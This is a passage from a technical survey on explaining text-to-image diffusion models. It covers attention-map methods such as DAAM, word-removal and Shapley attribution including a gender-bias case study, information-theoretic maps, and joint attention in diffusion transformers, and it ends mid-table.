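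They conclude that a cross-attention map contains features of the word itself, so copying it can carry the old content into the new image. In their examples, copying the maps in all layers only partly changed a dog into a rabbit and failed to turn a black car coral. These edits did fail, but the classifier results allow a weaker interpretation. The map for "horse" is presumably horse-shaped, and each color word has its own key vector, which could shift the overall level of its attention weights. A classifier could use either clue even if the map contained little of the word's meaning.

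### DAAM: one heat map per word

Hertz and colleagues averaged some maps for display but kept the heads separate when editing. Tang and colleagues turned the raw weights into a general attribution method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which many later studies use as their baseline.

The method first records the cross-attention weights for a word from every head, in every layer, at every denoising step. The layers work at different resolutions. In a layer with a 16 by 16 grid, one cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 512-pixel image, while a finer layer has smaller cells. DAAM therefore enlarges each map to a common size with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the cells, and adds them all up:

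$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{i,j,\ell}\Big(\tilde F^{(i)\downarrow}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]+\tilde F^{(i)\uparrow}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y]\Big).$$

Here $k$ is the word, $i$ the layer, $t_j$ the denoising step and $\ell$ the head. $\tilde F$ is an enlarged map, and the arrows mark the half of the U-Net that scales the grid down and the half that scales it up again. The result is a soft heat map. To get a region with a definite edge, DAAM keeps the pixels that reach a fraction $\tau$ of the map's highest value:

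$$D^{\tau}_k[x,y]=\mathbb{I}\Big(D_k[x,y]\ge\tau\max_{x',y'}D_k[x',y']\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the map for "dog" has the values 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1 on five patches of the picture. With $\tau=0.4$ the cutoff is 4, so the region consists of the first three patches. If the dog in fact occupies the first, second and fourth, the two regions share two patches and together cover four. Their intersection over union, the overlap divided by the combined area, is 0.5. Averaged over many cases, this becomes the mean intersection over union, or mIoU, which papers usually give as a percentage.

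The cutoff is relative to each word's own maximum, so every word gets a region, however little weight it received. Tang and colleagues scale their displayed maps similarly, and note that a comma in one example has a clear-looking map but very weak weights.

### Comparing the maps with outlined objects

To test the maps on nouns, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They generated another 100 from the same captions with the nouns randomly shuffled, to test the method on scenes that were probably not in the model's training data. Two annotators outlined by hand every countable noun that appeared in the images. The table gives the mIoU between these outlines and the regions from DAAM and several image segmentation models, first for COCO's 80 object classes and then for all nouns.

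| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Shuffled nouns, 80 classes | Shuffled nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as the region | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO (no training labels) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, $\tau=0.4$ | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg (trained on labeled regions) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former (trained on the 80 classes) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

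DAAM scores far higher than marking the whole image would, and it still performs well on the shuffled captions. Its lead over STEGO is less impressive than it looks because only DAAM has access to the prompt, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. CLIPSeg, which also receives the words, scores about 11 points higher than DAAM on all nouns in the COCO captions. Mask2Former's score drops on all nouns because it can label only 80 classes. The choice of cutoff affects DAAM's results somewhat, with its score on the 80 classes falling from 64.8 to 59.0 at $\tau=0.5$.

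An mIoU near 60 means that a typical region finds the object but misses part of it or spills over its edges. It also measures agreement with where the object is, which may differ from where the word had its effect. (The section on checking explanations takes up whether segmentation can test the latter.)

### Verbs, adverbs and numerals

In a picture of people running, the word "running" has no single correct outline, because it could cover only the legs or also the swinging arms. For words other than nouns, Tang and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the maps. They took 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in COCO, giving 2,800 word-prompt pairs, and generated an image and a map for each pair. Three raters per pair saw the image, the map and the prompt with the word in red, and rated how well the map reflected the word, from "bad" to "excellent". Raters could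 also mark the word as too abstract, and a single such vote removed the pair.

Six parts of speech had enough pairs left to analyze. Maps for adjectives, verbs, nouns and proper nouns were rated close to "good" or slightly above it. Numerals and adverbs did worst, closer to "fair", though more than 80% of their maps were still rated fair or better. In one example, the map for a numeral followed the edges of the giraffes being counted. Prepositions, articles, conjunctions and punctuation were mostly excluded as too abstract, and "while" in our example would probably have been too.

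These ratings measure plausibility, or how right an explanation looks to a person. A rater who sees the map for "blue" highlight the blue part of a teapot will approve, whether or not the model used those weights to make the teapot blue. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They concede that a map for "quickly" might serve equally well for "running", and they present the study as a check that the maps are not "meaningless blotches".

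### Adjectives that spread and animals that merge

Tang and colleagues then generated images for 1,000 COCO captions and compared the maps of 8,000 pairs of grammatically linked words. They computed the mIoU and the share of each word's region that lay inside the other's.

For an adjective and its noun, 78% of the noun's region lay inside the adjective's, but only 62% of the adjective's region lay inside the noun's. The adjective therefore usually covers the larger area, which is surprising because "red" in "red apple" describes only the apple. Verbs also extended beyond their objects, with 76% of the object's region inside the verb's and 46% of the verb's inside the object's. This is less surprising, since an action such as riding or throwing involves more than the thing acted on.

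The overlap scores need to be compared with a baseline. Pairs of unrelated words in the same caption had an mIoU of 47.5, only slightly below the 51.1 for adjectives and their nouns. The score was 66.6 for words that refer to the same thing and only 38.2 for nouns joined by "and". Since the maps of unrelated words overlap this much, overlap alone doesn't show that the model has linked two words.

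Changing the prompt also provides evidence about adjectives. Tang and colleagues started from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", where the map for "rusty" spread widely. They then used Prompt-to-Prompt to swap the adjective while holding all the cross-attention maps fixed. "Metallic" produced a grey shed and "wooden" produced a wooden one. In a prompt about a ball rolling down a hill, "spiky" gave the hill blades of grass. In these few examples, adjectives with broad maps also had broad effects on the image.

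Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested the same idea by restricting where the adjective could act. Their method generates the image once and averages the cross-attention maps. It then generates again from the same noise, but sets the adjective's attention score to minus infinity wherever the noun's map falls below a threshold, so the adjective's weight there is zero after softmax. The test prompts named two objects in two colors, and annotators checked for leakage, meaning that part of either object had the other's color. In DeepFloyd IF, an open model with the same design as Imagen, the restriction reduced leakage from 73.0% of cases to 60.6%. The share of images with both objects in the right color rose from 35.6% to 43.1%. In Stable Diffusion, leakage fell from 64.9% to 56.8%, but there they had also changed how the text encoder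 handles phrases, so the drop can't be credited to the restricted attention alone.

The DeepFloyd result is better evidence about the maps than a good mIoU would be, because it shows that the adjective's attention outside the noun's region affected the image. Most of the leakage remained after this fix, though, which suggests that it had another cause.

Pairs of similar objects cause a different kind of failure. When asked for "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often draws only one. Tang and colleagues generated images for 1,000 such prompts, about half with objects of the same kind and half with objects of different kinds, such as a cake and a bus. Annotators found both objects in 52% of the images for similar pairs and 61% for dissimilar ones. The two words' maps overlapped more in the similar pairs, with an mIoU of 0.467 compared with 0.229 in the dissimilar ones. For both kinds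 of pair, images whose maps overlapped more were less often correct. Depending on the kind of pair, 72% to 78% of images were correct where the mIoU was at most 0.4, and 10% to 36% were correct where it was 0.6 or more.

High overlap is thus a useful warning that an object may be missing, but it may not explain why. If the prompt names two animals and the model draws only one, the maps for both words will overlap on that animal, whatever caused the omission.

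### Mixing in the text encoder

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured how much the text encoder mixes the words before attention uses their vectors. They encoded the full prompt to get one vector $h_i$ per token, and separately encoded a sequence of only padding (the filler that brings short prompts up to a fixed length) to get neutral vectors $p_i$. They then kept $h_i$ for the tokens they wanted to study and replaced every other $h_i$ with $p_i$. An image generated from this mixture shows what the kept vectors contain on their own. For each noun or adjective, they compared this image with one generated from the word alone as a prompt. If another thing from the prompt appeared only in the first image, its meaning had leaked into the word's vector. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, judged the images.

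Most of the detailed results come from FLUX-schnell, an open diffusion transformer that uses T5 as its main text encoder. Of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, 10.65% showed leakage. In "a green dog", the vector at "dog" produced no green. But in "a pool by a table", the vector at "pool" produced a pool table, and a zebra to the right of a bus station became a zebra crossing. The exact share is uncertain because Qwen2-VL agreed with human annotators on only 81% of the cases they checked for this kind of leakage.

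When a word does leak, its map is misleading. The map for "pool" could outline the pool table perfectly and get a high mIoU without showing that "table" was responsible for half of what appears in that region.

Liu and colleagues found more mixing than the "green dog" result suggests. They trained their classifier to name the car's color from the map for "car" instead of the map for the color word. Across the five colors they report, accuracy averaged about 43%, compared with roughly 84% from the color word's own map and about 10%, the level of guessing, from the map for "a". This pattern fits the fact that CLIP passes information only from earlier words to later ones, which allows "car", but not "a", to pick up the color.

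Part of the difference probably comes from the models and part from the tests. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP and not T5, although Kaplan and colleagues report that their main results held for a model with CLIP too. And a classifier may detect a trace of "green" in the map for "car" that would be far too weak to color a picture. (Some of that trace may also come from the image side, because the queries at those positions come from a picture that already contains a green car.)

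The encoder can also concentrate a word's meaning in one token's vector. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector at "lic" produced a pelican. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector at "Gate" was enough. In names and words of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the named thing when used alone. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced such tokens with padding, 98% of the images that had matched their prompt still did. Averaging the maps over all the pieces of "pelican" would therefore give equal weight to two tokens that contribute little to the image.

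### Padding and the end of the prompt

Even padding can influence the picture. CLIP's text encoder always outputs 77 vectors, so most of them are padding when the prompt has only six words, and the image positions can still give them weight. *Padding Tone* (2025) uses the same kind of replacement to test whether these vectors matter, with 500 prompts and ten seeds per prompt in each of six models. It generates one set of images from the word vectors with neutral padding, and another from the original padding vectors with the words blanked out.

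Whether padding affects the image depends on the model. It has effectively no influence in Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, because their image networks were trained on top of a frozen text encoder that had not been trained to store information for the image network there. This problem therefore doesn't affect DAAM's tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Padding does carry content in two models whose text encoder was trained together with the image network. In one of them, LLaMA-UNet, which joins a language model to a U-Net, images generated from padding alone were closer to the originals than images generated from words alone (0.48 against 7.37 on a measure of distance between sets of images). For this model, a map over only the prompt's words would leave out the vectors that matter most.

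FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 fall in between. Their padding is empty after encoding, but joint attention can write information into it during generation. *Padding Tone* compares this padding to a register, where the network stores information for later use. *Seg4Diff* shows something similar in a diffusion transformer, where single padding tokens lined up with distinct regions of the image even without a prompt.

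CLIP adds a marker at the end of each prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, both this marker and the words received substantial attention weight from image positions in the main areas of the picture. Because the marker comes last, its vector can contain information from the whole prompt. The map for "dog" therefore leaves out any influence the word has through the marker.

### Heads that track different things

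DAAM weights all attention heads equally, but different heads respond to different kinds of content. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) averages only the maps from the heads that respond most to the concept in question. To find these heads, the researchers use a scoring method from their earlier work, with 34 concepts, such as animals and electronics, and ten words for each. While the model generates random images, the method feeds every head one word from each concept and gives the head a point for the concept that receives the most attention on average. The totals over many images and steps show which concepts each head responds to most.

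Their test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. They generated 100 images from prompts like "photo of a monkey", using ten animals and ten seeds for each. They then compared the maps with outlines from an automatic segmentation tool. At a cutoff of 0.4, the 30 heads that scored highest for animals reached an mIoU of 77.7, compared with 75.4 for DAAM, which used all 128. The 30 lowest-scoring heads reached 61.7.

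The gap between the best and worst heads is large enough to show that heads differ. The improvement over DAAM is much less certain. At the same cutoff, the score was 70.0 with 20 heads and 74.1 with 40, both below DAAM. Park and colleagues chose to use 30 heads based on the same 100 images, and the test covers one concept in one model. The images were also easy, which is probably why DAAM scores much higher here than on the COCO captions.

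In one example, the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" produced a rodent and a computer mouse in the same image. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The map from the animal heads covered only the rodent, and the map from the electronics heads covered only the device. Summing over all heads would have hidden that the model had used both senses of the word.

### Changes over the denoising steps

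DAAM also adds up all the denoising steps. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, keep the steps apart. They recorded DAAM maps at each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 60 prompts, which ranged from single objects to full scenes, and used the same 16 seeds throughout. To measure how spread out a map is, they scale it so that its values $p(i)$ add up to one and compute the entropy

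$$H=-\sum_i p(i)\log p(i).$$

If a map covers four positions evenly, its entropy is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If one position has a weight of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. The distance between the maps of consecutive steps measures how much a map is still changing.

For "a bird on a branch", the maps began broad and changed considerably between steps, then settled in the middle and changed only slightly at the end. Xiao and Legrady show such patterns in case studies but don't report averages over the 60 prompts. Their interface divides the process into four phases, which they describe as a reading aid, not as actual stages in the model. A pilot with eight people suggested that the displays are understandable, but Xiao and Legrady worry that viewers may take the maps as proof that a word caused what they see.

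Including the broad early maps in DAAM's sum improves segmentation. Tang and colleagues restricted the sum to the first or last few steps and found that every step they added helped, as did every layer. Trusca and colleagues could stop their first run after 10% of the steps and keep over 99% of their method's accuracy. The early maps apparently have imprecise edges but are already in the right place, which agrees with Hertz and colleagues' finding that the layout forms early.

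Timing also affects whether a high attention weight is evidence that a word caused part of the image. Late in the process, a position that already shows dog fur has a query that matches the word "dog" well, so the weight is high because the dog is already there. An early weight, computed when the position is still mostly noise, is a better candidate for a cause. DAAM adds early and late weights together, so its maps do not distinguish the two.

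*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) added a concept to the prompt partway through generation in Stable Diffusion XL. The added word's cross-attention map was typically clear and focused when the addition came at a step where it usually succeeded, and weaker or less coherent when it came at a step where it usually failed. In FLUX, *Diffusion Probe* (2026) links scattered or unstable maps in the early steps to objects that come out badly, and uses the early maps to predict image quality before generation finishes.

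## Can a word's effect on an image be measured without reading attention?

The simplest alternative to reading attention is to remove a word from the prompt, generate again and compare the pictures. This works for generators of any architecture and measures a change in the output. Witteveen and Andrews (2022), in *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*, proposed ways to measure the effect of particular words months after Stable Diffusion's release, mainly to help artists choose prompts. Other methods keep the picture fixed and compare the network's noise predictions with and without the word.

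### Removing a word, for one seed and for several

Suppose we want to know whether the word "barks" in the prompt "a dog barks while rain falls" makes a model draw the dog with its mouth open. We generate pictures from the full prompt and from the same prompt without "barks", and a classifier estimates the probability that the mouth is open. The numbers below are invented.

| Seed | With "barks" | Without "barks" | Difference |
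|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

With seed 1, "barks" appears to account for most of the open mouth. But any edit can change the dog's pose, and replacing "while" with "as" might have closed the mouth too. With seed 2, removing "barks" has the opposite effect. The average of 0.25 describes the word's general effect on pictures from this prompt, but its standard error is about 0.18, so four seeds are too few to rule out no effect. With the same spread, reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 55 seeds.

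Image editing can keep more of the picture fixed while the words change. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) applies LIME-style changes to an editing model's instructions and pairs every altered instruction with the same input photograph. The results should be easier to compare than pictures generated from scratch, but the scores explain an edit to a photograph rather than the generation of a whole scene.

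### Which word makes the doctor a man?

Averages over many images suit questions about bias, which concern what a prompt usually produces. In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023) looked for the words that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw mostly men. Deleting "doctor" from "a respected doctor at the hospital" would break the sentence, so they replaced the word. They used BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words, to generate substitutes such as "physician" and "nurse". Stable Diffusion then made one image per altered prompt, and CLIP labeled the person in it as male or female.

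For a prompt of $k$ words, let $P_S(g)$ be the share of images that show group $g$ after the words in the set $S$ have been replaced. The influence of word $i$ is

$$TI(i)=\sum_{\substack{S\not\ni i\\ |S|\le r-1}}\frac{P_S(g)-P_{S\cup\{i\}}(g)}{\binom{k-1}{|S|}}.$$

With $r=1$, the only set is the empty one, and the score is the change from replacing word $i$ alone. With $r=2$, the formula adds the average change when one other word has already been replaced. With $r=k$, the sum covers every subset and equals $k$ times the Shapley value. The table gives the results for $r=1$, where a positive influence means the word pushes the images toward men.

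| Word replaced | Share of images labeled female | Influence toward male |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | |
| a | 0.133 | −0.027 |
| respected | 0.267 | +0.107 |
| doctor | 0.533 | +0.373 |
| at | 0.200 | +0.040 |
| the | 0.200 | +0.040 |
| hospital | 0.000 | −0.160 |

The shares for the altered prompts are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests 15 images per replaced word. Fifteen images are enough to show an effect as large as the one for "doctor", but probably not the others. Lin and colleagues interpret the score for "hospital" as a slight female bias. Yet if the true share of women were still 0.16 after replacing "hospital", a set of 15 images would include no women about 7% of the time. Lin and colleagues prove that the chance of a given error shrinks exponentially as the number of images grows, but this guarantee is weak for a sample of 15.

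A word's measured influence also depends on which substitutes BERT proposes. One of its replacements for "respected" was "female", which would produce a woman whatever effect "respected" has. "Surgeon" and "nurse" are both plausible replacements for "doctor", but they would probably give quite different scores.

CLIP's gender labels are another source of error. CLIP labeled celebrity photographs with 98% accuracy, but on 140 people cropped from the generated images it agreed with DeepFace, a face-analysis system, only 84% of the time. Judging by the reported precision and recall, CLIP labeled about 33 of them as female and DeepFace 13. Lin and colleagues regard the two sets of labels as consistent, but a gap this large could noticeably change the estimated share of women. It matters less for comparing the effects of different words if CLIP makes the same mistakes throughout.

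They also ran the method on 150 prompts of the form "a confident doctor at the mall", combining six adjectives, five occupations and five places. On average, "nurse", "caring", "sensitive" and "salon" pushed the images toward women, while "doctor", "scientist", "confident" and "rational" pushed them toward men. These averages are more convincing than the scores for a single prompt because each word appears in at least 25 prompts. Generating 15 images for each original prompt and for each version with one word replaced would require 15,750 images.

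*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* also uses word replacement to create image pairs. For evaluation, it keeps only pairs whose images clearly show the two different values of the edited attribute. This selection is reasonable for finding the components that carry an attribute, but it would exaggerate a word's average influence because it discards the prompts where the edit had no effect.

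### Words that stand in for each other and words that need each other

Replacing one word at a time can miss a strong bias. For "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", every word scored zero at $r=1$. The original prompt produced only images of men, and so did every version with one word replaced, because the remaining words were enough to produce the same result. At $r=2$, "ceo" and "company" had the largest influence toward men.

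Suppose a prompt contains two words, and either one is enough to make a property appear in the image. Removing one word changes nothing, so scores based on removing one word at a time give both words zero. If the property requires both words, removing either one eliminates it, so each word gets the full effect of 1 and the scores add up to twice the total. Shapley values give each word 0.5 in both of these extreme cases. These values add up to the correct total, but they don't show whether the words duplicate each other or work only in combination.

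The number of images needed grows quickly as more combinations are covered. The seven-word CEO prompt needs 8 versions at $r=1$, 29 at $r=2$ and 128 for all subsets. At 15 images per version, that is 120, 435 and 1,920 images. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values for contributors of training images, notes that each query takes a lot of computation for a large model like FLUX.

*VerifyPrompt* (2024) also defines a Shapley value for each prompt token, using CLIP's score for how well the image matches the prompt. It suggests estimating this value from the drop in the score when one token is removed. This estimate is reliable only if the tokens don't interact, and it would fail in both of the extreme cases above.

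### From denoising error to information

*Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures a word's effect without regenerating the image. The method adds noise to a finished image, either a photograph or a generated picture, and compares how well the network predicts that noise with and without the word in the prompt. If "dog" makes the noise easier to predict at some position, the word carries information about what is there.

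They work on the latent $x$ and add noise $\epsilon$ at many levels:

$$x_\alpha=\sqrt{\sigma(\alpha)}\,x+\sqrt{\sigma(-\alpha)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \sigma(\alpha)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. At $\alpha=0$ the two are equally strong, and lower values mean more noise. Let $\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|y)$ be the network's noise prediction given the text $y$. For the best possible denoiser, a result from information theory connects the prediction error to the probability of the image:

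$$-\log p(x|y)=\frac12\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|y)\|^2\big]\,d\alpha+\text{constant}.$$

The integral adds up the average error over all noise levels. A low total means that the image is probable given the text.

To isolate a word $w$, write this equation once for the whole prompt and once for the rest of the prompt, $c$, without the word. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

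$$\log\frac{p(x|w,c)}{p(x|c)}=\frac12\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|w,c)\|^2\big]\,d\alpha.$$

The left side measures how much more probable the image becomes when the word is added to the prompt. Its average over images and captions is the conditional mutual information, the information about the image that the word adds to the rest of the caption.

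The squared errors are sums over the positions of the latent, so each position $j$ has its own share, and these shares form a map. Kong and colleagues usually draw the map with a less noisy formula that compares the two predictions directly:

$$i_j=\frac12\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\big(\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|c)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha|w,c)\big)_j^2\big]\,d\alpha.$$

An invented example shows why a word's average gain can be computed without the true noise. At one position and noise level, the prediction is 0.4 without "dog" and 0.8 with it, and the true noise is equally likely to be 1.0 or 0.6. If it is 1.0, the word reduces the squared error from 0.36 to 0.04, a gain of 0.32. If it is 0.6, the squared error is 0.04 either way, so the gain is zero. The average gain is 0.16, which equals the squared difference between the predictions, $(0.8-0.4)^2$. This works because 0.8 is the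 best estimate given the word. In general, the best possible denoiser's errors have no pattern it could use to improve, so the cross term in the square averages to zero.

If the squared differences at three noise levels spaced 2 apart are 0.02, 0.16 and 0.06, the integral is roughly 2 × 0.24 = 0.48, and half of that is 0.24. The result is in nats because the logarithms are natural, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to about 0.35 bits.

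The two formulas agree on average, but not for every image. The original is negative when a word makes the picture less probable, but the squared version is never negative, so its map looks the same whether a word improved the prediction or made it worse. A trained network also only approximates the best denoiser. Kong and colleagues note that the errors enter with opposite signs, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

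The method takes less compute than replacing words. With 100 noise levels, mapping all six words of our prompt takes about 700 passes through the network, because each level needs one pass with the full prompt and six with a word missing. These passes can run in parallel. Replacing words would take 6,300 passes to generate fifteen images for each of seven prompts, at 30 steps with guidance. But the user needs access to the noise predictions, which a service that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide. Removing a word can still leave an unnatural prompt, such as "a person holding an".

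### Informative parts are not whole objects

Kong and colleagues compared their conditional-information maps with DAAM's attention maps on 6,927 combinations of a photograph, a caption and an object named in the caption, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. With 100 steps, the mIoU with the object outlines was 33.2 for their maps and 34.9 for DAAM's. Marking the whole photograph scored 14.9. They chose the cutoff for each method that gave the highest score on this same data, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

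A combined method reached 42.7. Kong and colleagues describe it as still reading DAAM's attention weights, but collecting them while the network denoises independently noised copies of the image. The improvement may come from that way of adding noise, so the result isn't evidence that the two kinds of map complement each other.

Information maps highlight the parts that distinguish an object, such as an elephant's tusks or a horse's face. They can also highlight informative things outside the object, such as an airplane's vapor trail. When the caption also contained "turboprop", the word "airplane" added almost nothing, so its conditional map did not highlight the plane. A map for "airplane" without the rest of the caption did. Neither result is necessarily an error, because the conditional map measures only what the word adds to the rest of the caption.

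The choice of map matters even more for abstract words. Across images, the information a noun carried alone correlated at 0.89 with the information it added to its caption. For verbs, adjectives, prepositions and other abstract words, the correlation was 0.17, and most of them added almost nothing once the network had the rest of the caption. Kong and colleagues judge the maps made from an abstract word alone to be better than attention maps, particularly for adjectives and adverbs, but they base this on example pictures.

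Their test of word relations better shows when to expect an effect. They used the information estimate to choose between a photograph's correct caption and one with its parts rearranged. Accuracy was 69.1% over all relations, where guessing gives 50%. It was 84.1% for "wearing" but only 51.2% for "to the left of", which had 7,741 examples. So we should not expect "left" to have much effect on where this model puts a dog, even if the word's heat map looks clear.

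### Predicting what happens when a word goes

Kong and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict the effect of deleting a word. Using a real photograph and its caption, they ran the generation process backwards to recover the noise that would produce the photograph, then ran the process forwards with a word missing from the caption. Because the recovered noise was specific to that photograph, the new image usually kept much of the original detail, unlike the images in the cake experiment by Hertz and colleagues.

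In one photograph of a woman in a hospital, omitting "bed" from the caption did not change the bed, presumably because a hospital scene already implies one. The attention map for "bed" highlighted the bed anyway, while the conditional information was low. Across the 100 images, the correlations with the actual change were as follows.

| | Conditional information | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Total change in the image | 0.34 | 0.24 |
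| Change at each pixel | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Information did better on both measures, but its correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in how much the images changed, so Kong and colleagues' description of it as a much better predictor seems generous. Both kinds of map did well when the change stayed local, and in one such image attention did slightly better than information (0.77 versus 0.73). Both did badly when a small edit changed the whole scene, because an early difference can grow over the following steps. Low information was a fairly reliable sign that deleting the word would change little, but high information was a poor guide to where a change would appear.

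A high attention or information score for a word doesn't guarantee that removing the word will change the image much. In *DiffusionPID*, Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024) removed "mouse" from a prompt that also contained "laptop". The image barely changed, although the maps from attention and from both versions of Kong's method were strong for "mouse". Removing "laptop" changed the image drastically. This doesn't contradict Kong and colleagues' finding that deleting a word with low information changes little. The comparison, like many in *DiffusionPID*, comes from selected pictures.

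### Splitting information between two words

Zawar and colleagues try to separate the cases that Shapley values merge. They divide the information two words carry about an image into a redundant part that both provide, a unique part for each word, and a synergistic part that exists only when the words occur together:

$$m_{12}=r+u_1+u_2+s.$$

In a prompt about swinging a baseball bat, they found high synergy between "bat" and "baseball", which together specify the sports equipment rather than the animal. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the animal for "mole" in a prompt about a coworker, the synergy between "mole" and the context words was low. The low score is consistent with the error but doesn't explain why the model failed to use the context.

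The redundant part depends on a debatable definition. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the information each word carries alone, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ measure how rare the words are, calculated as the negative logarithms of their probabilities according to BERT. Then

$$r=\min(h_1,h_2)-\min(h_1-m_1,\;h_2-m_2),\qquad u_k=m_k-r,$$

and synergy is whatever remains of $m_{12}$. Suppose "cat" has a rarity of 5 bits and "elephant" 8 bits. At some position "cat" carries 0.1 bits of information and "elephant" none. The formula gives $r=5-\min(4.9,8)=0.1$, so it counts the information as shared even though only "cat" provides it.

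When the gap in rarity exceeds the information at each position, the formula makes the redundancy map identical to the more common word's information map. This probably happens often, since Kong and colleagues drew their maps on a scale that ended at 0.15 bits per pixel. A redundancy map that is bright where the model fused a cat with an elephant is therefore weak evidence that the model confused the two words.

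The same problem affects the bias results. Zawar and colleagues paired 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and scaled the redundancy values to run from 0 to 1. "Doctor" scored 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while "teacher" scored 0.098 with "male" and 0.419 with "female". The higher score for "doctor" with "male" agrees with the word-replacement experiment on an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, but I trust the replacement result more because it comes from counting who appears in the pictures.

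### Gradients without a full generation

Gradients can also measure how a prompt affects a diffusion model's prediction. *ELROND* (2026) computes them with respect to the conditioning input, the vector that specifies what to draw. It tests the method on a small model of circles with six known attributes, so the results can be checked. Each of 100 trials adds noise to a picture of one circle, makes a single prediction from neutral conditioning, and uses a second circle to compute the gradient. The gradient should point toward the second circle's attributes, and it correlated positively with the expected change for all six.

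Using a single prediction avoids the computation needed to trace gradients through every denoising step, which was Tang and colleagues' main objection to gradient methods. But the noise level matters, because some attributes barely respond to the conditioning at some levels, and averaging over all levels weakens the signal. The circles also have a separate number for each attribute, whereas a text encoder mixes the words in a prompt, so a gradient at the vector for "dog" can include the influence of other words.

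*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps. Its token scores add up exactly to the change in a target score when the prompt is inserted, and a negative score marks a token that suppresses the target. By contrast, Kong's information maps add up over the positions of an image but not over the words of the prompt. For example, "turboprop" and "airplane" can each add little given the other, even if together they determine most of the picture.

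## What replaces cross-attention maps in diffusion transformers?

Methods that remove words or compare noise predictions work the same way in any diffusion model. Attention maps like DAAM's come from a U-Net's separate cross-attention layers, which Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace with joint attention. One can still extract a map for a word from joint attention, but it is harder to interpret.

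### One attention table for words and image

Write $x$ for the image tokens and $p$ for the prompt tokens. A joint attention layer collects the queries, keys and values of both kinds and computes

$$o_x,o_p=\mathrm{softmax}(q_{xp}k_{xp}^{T})\,v_{xp}.$$

(This omits the division by $\sqrt d$.) The attention outputs for the image and the prompt are $o_x$ and $o_p$. The network transforms them further and adds them to the tokens' vectors, which go to the next layer. Text and image have separate weights for computing queries, keys and values in some layers and share one set in others, as *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains.

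*Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, 77 from CLIP and 256 from T5. The attention matrix is therefore 4,429 by 4,429, and it divides into four blocks.

| Queries (rows) | Keys (columns) | Flow of information |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Text | From the prompt into the image |
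| Text | Image | From the image into the prompt's vectors |
| Image | Image | Between image positions |
| Text | Text | Between words |

The first block, image-to-text, makes up only about 7% of the table, but it is where the prompt acts on the image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) analyzes only this block for that reason. The text-to-image block can also outline objects, and *Training-Free Text-Guided Color Editing with Multi-Modal Diffusion Transformer* (2025) shows masks extracted from both blocks. A high weight in the image-to-text block means that an image position took information from the word "dog", while in the text-to-image block it means that the vector at "dog" took information from that position. A paper that reports "cross-attention" from a diffusion transformer should specify which block it used.

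Attention weight is now divided among image positions as well as words. In the earlier toy table, the exponentials of the scores for "dog", "barks" and "rain" were 7, 2 and 1 at position 1, and 1, 1 and 8 at position 2. Suppose the exponentials for the two image positions are 20 and 10 at position 1, and 5 and 5 at position 2.

| | dog | barks | rain | position 1 | position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
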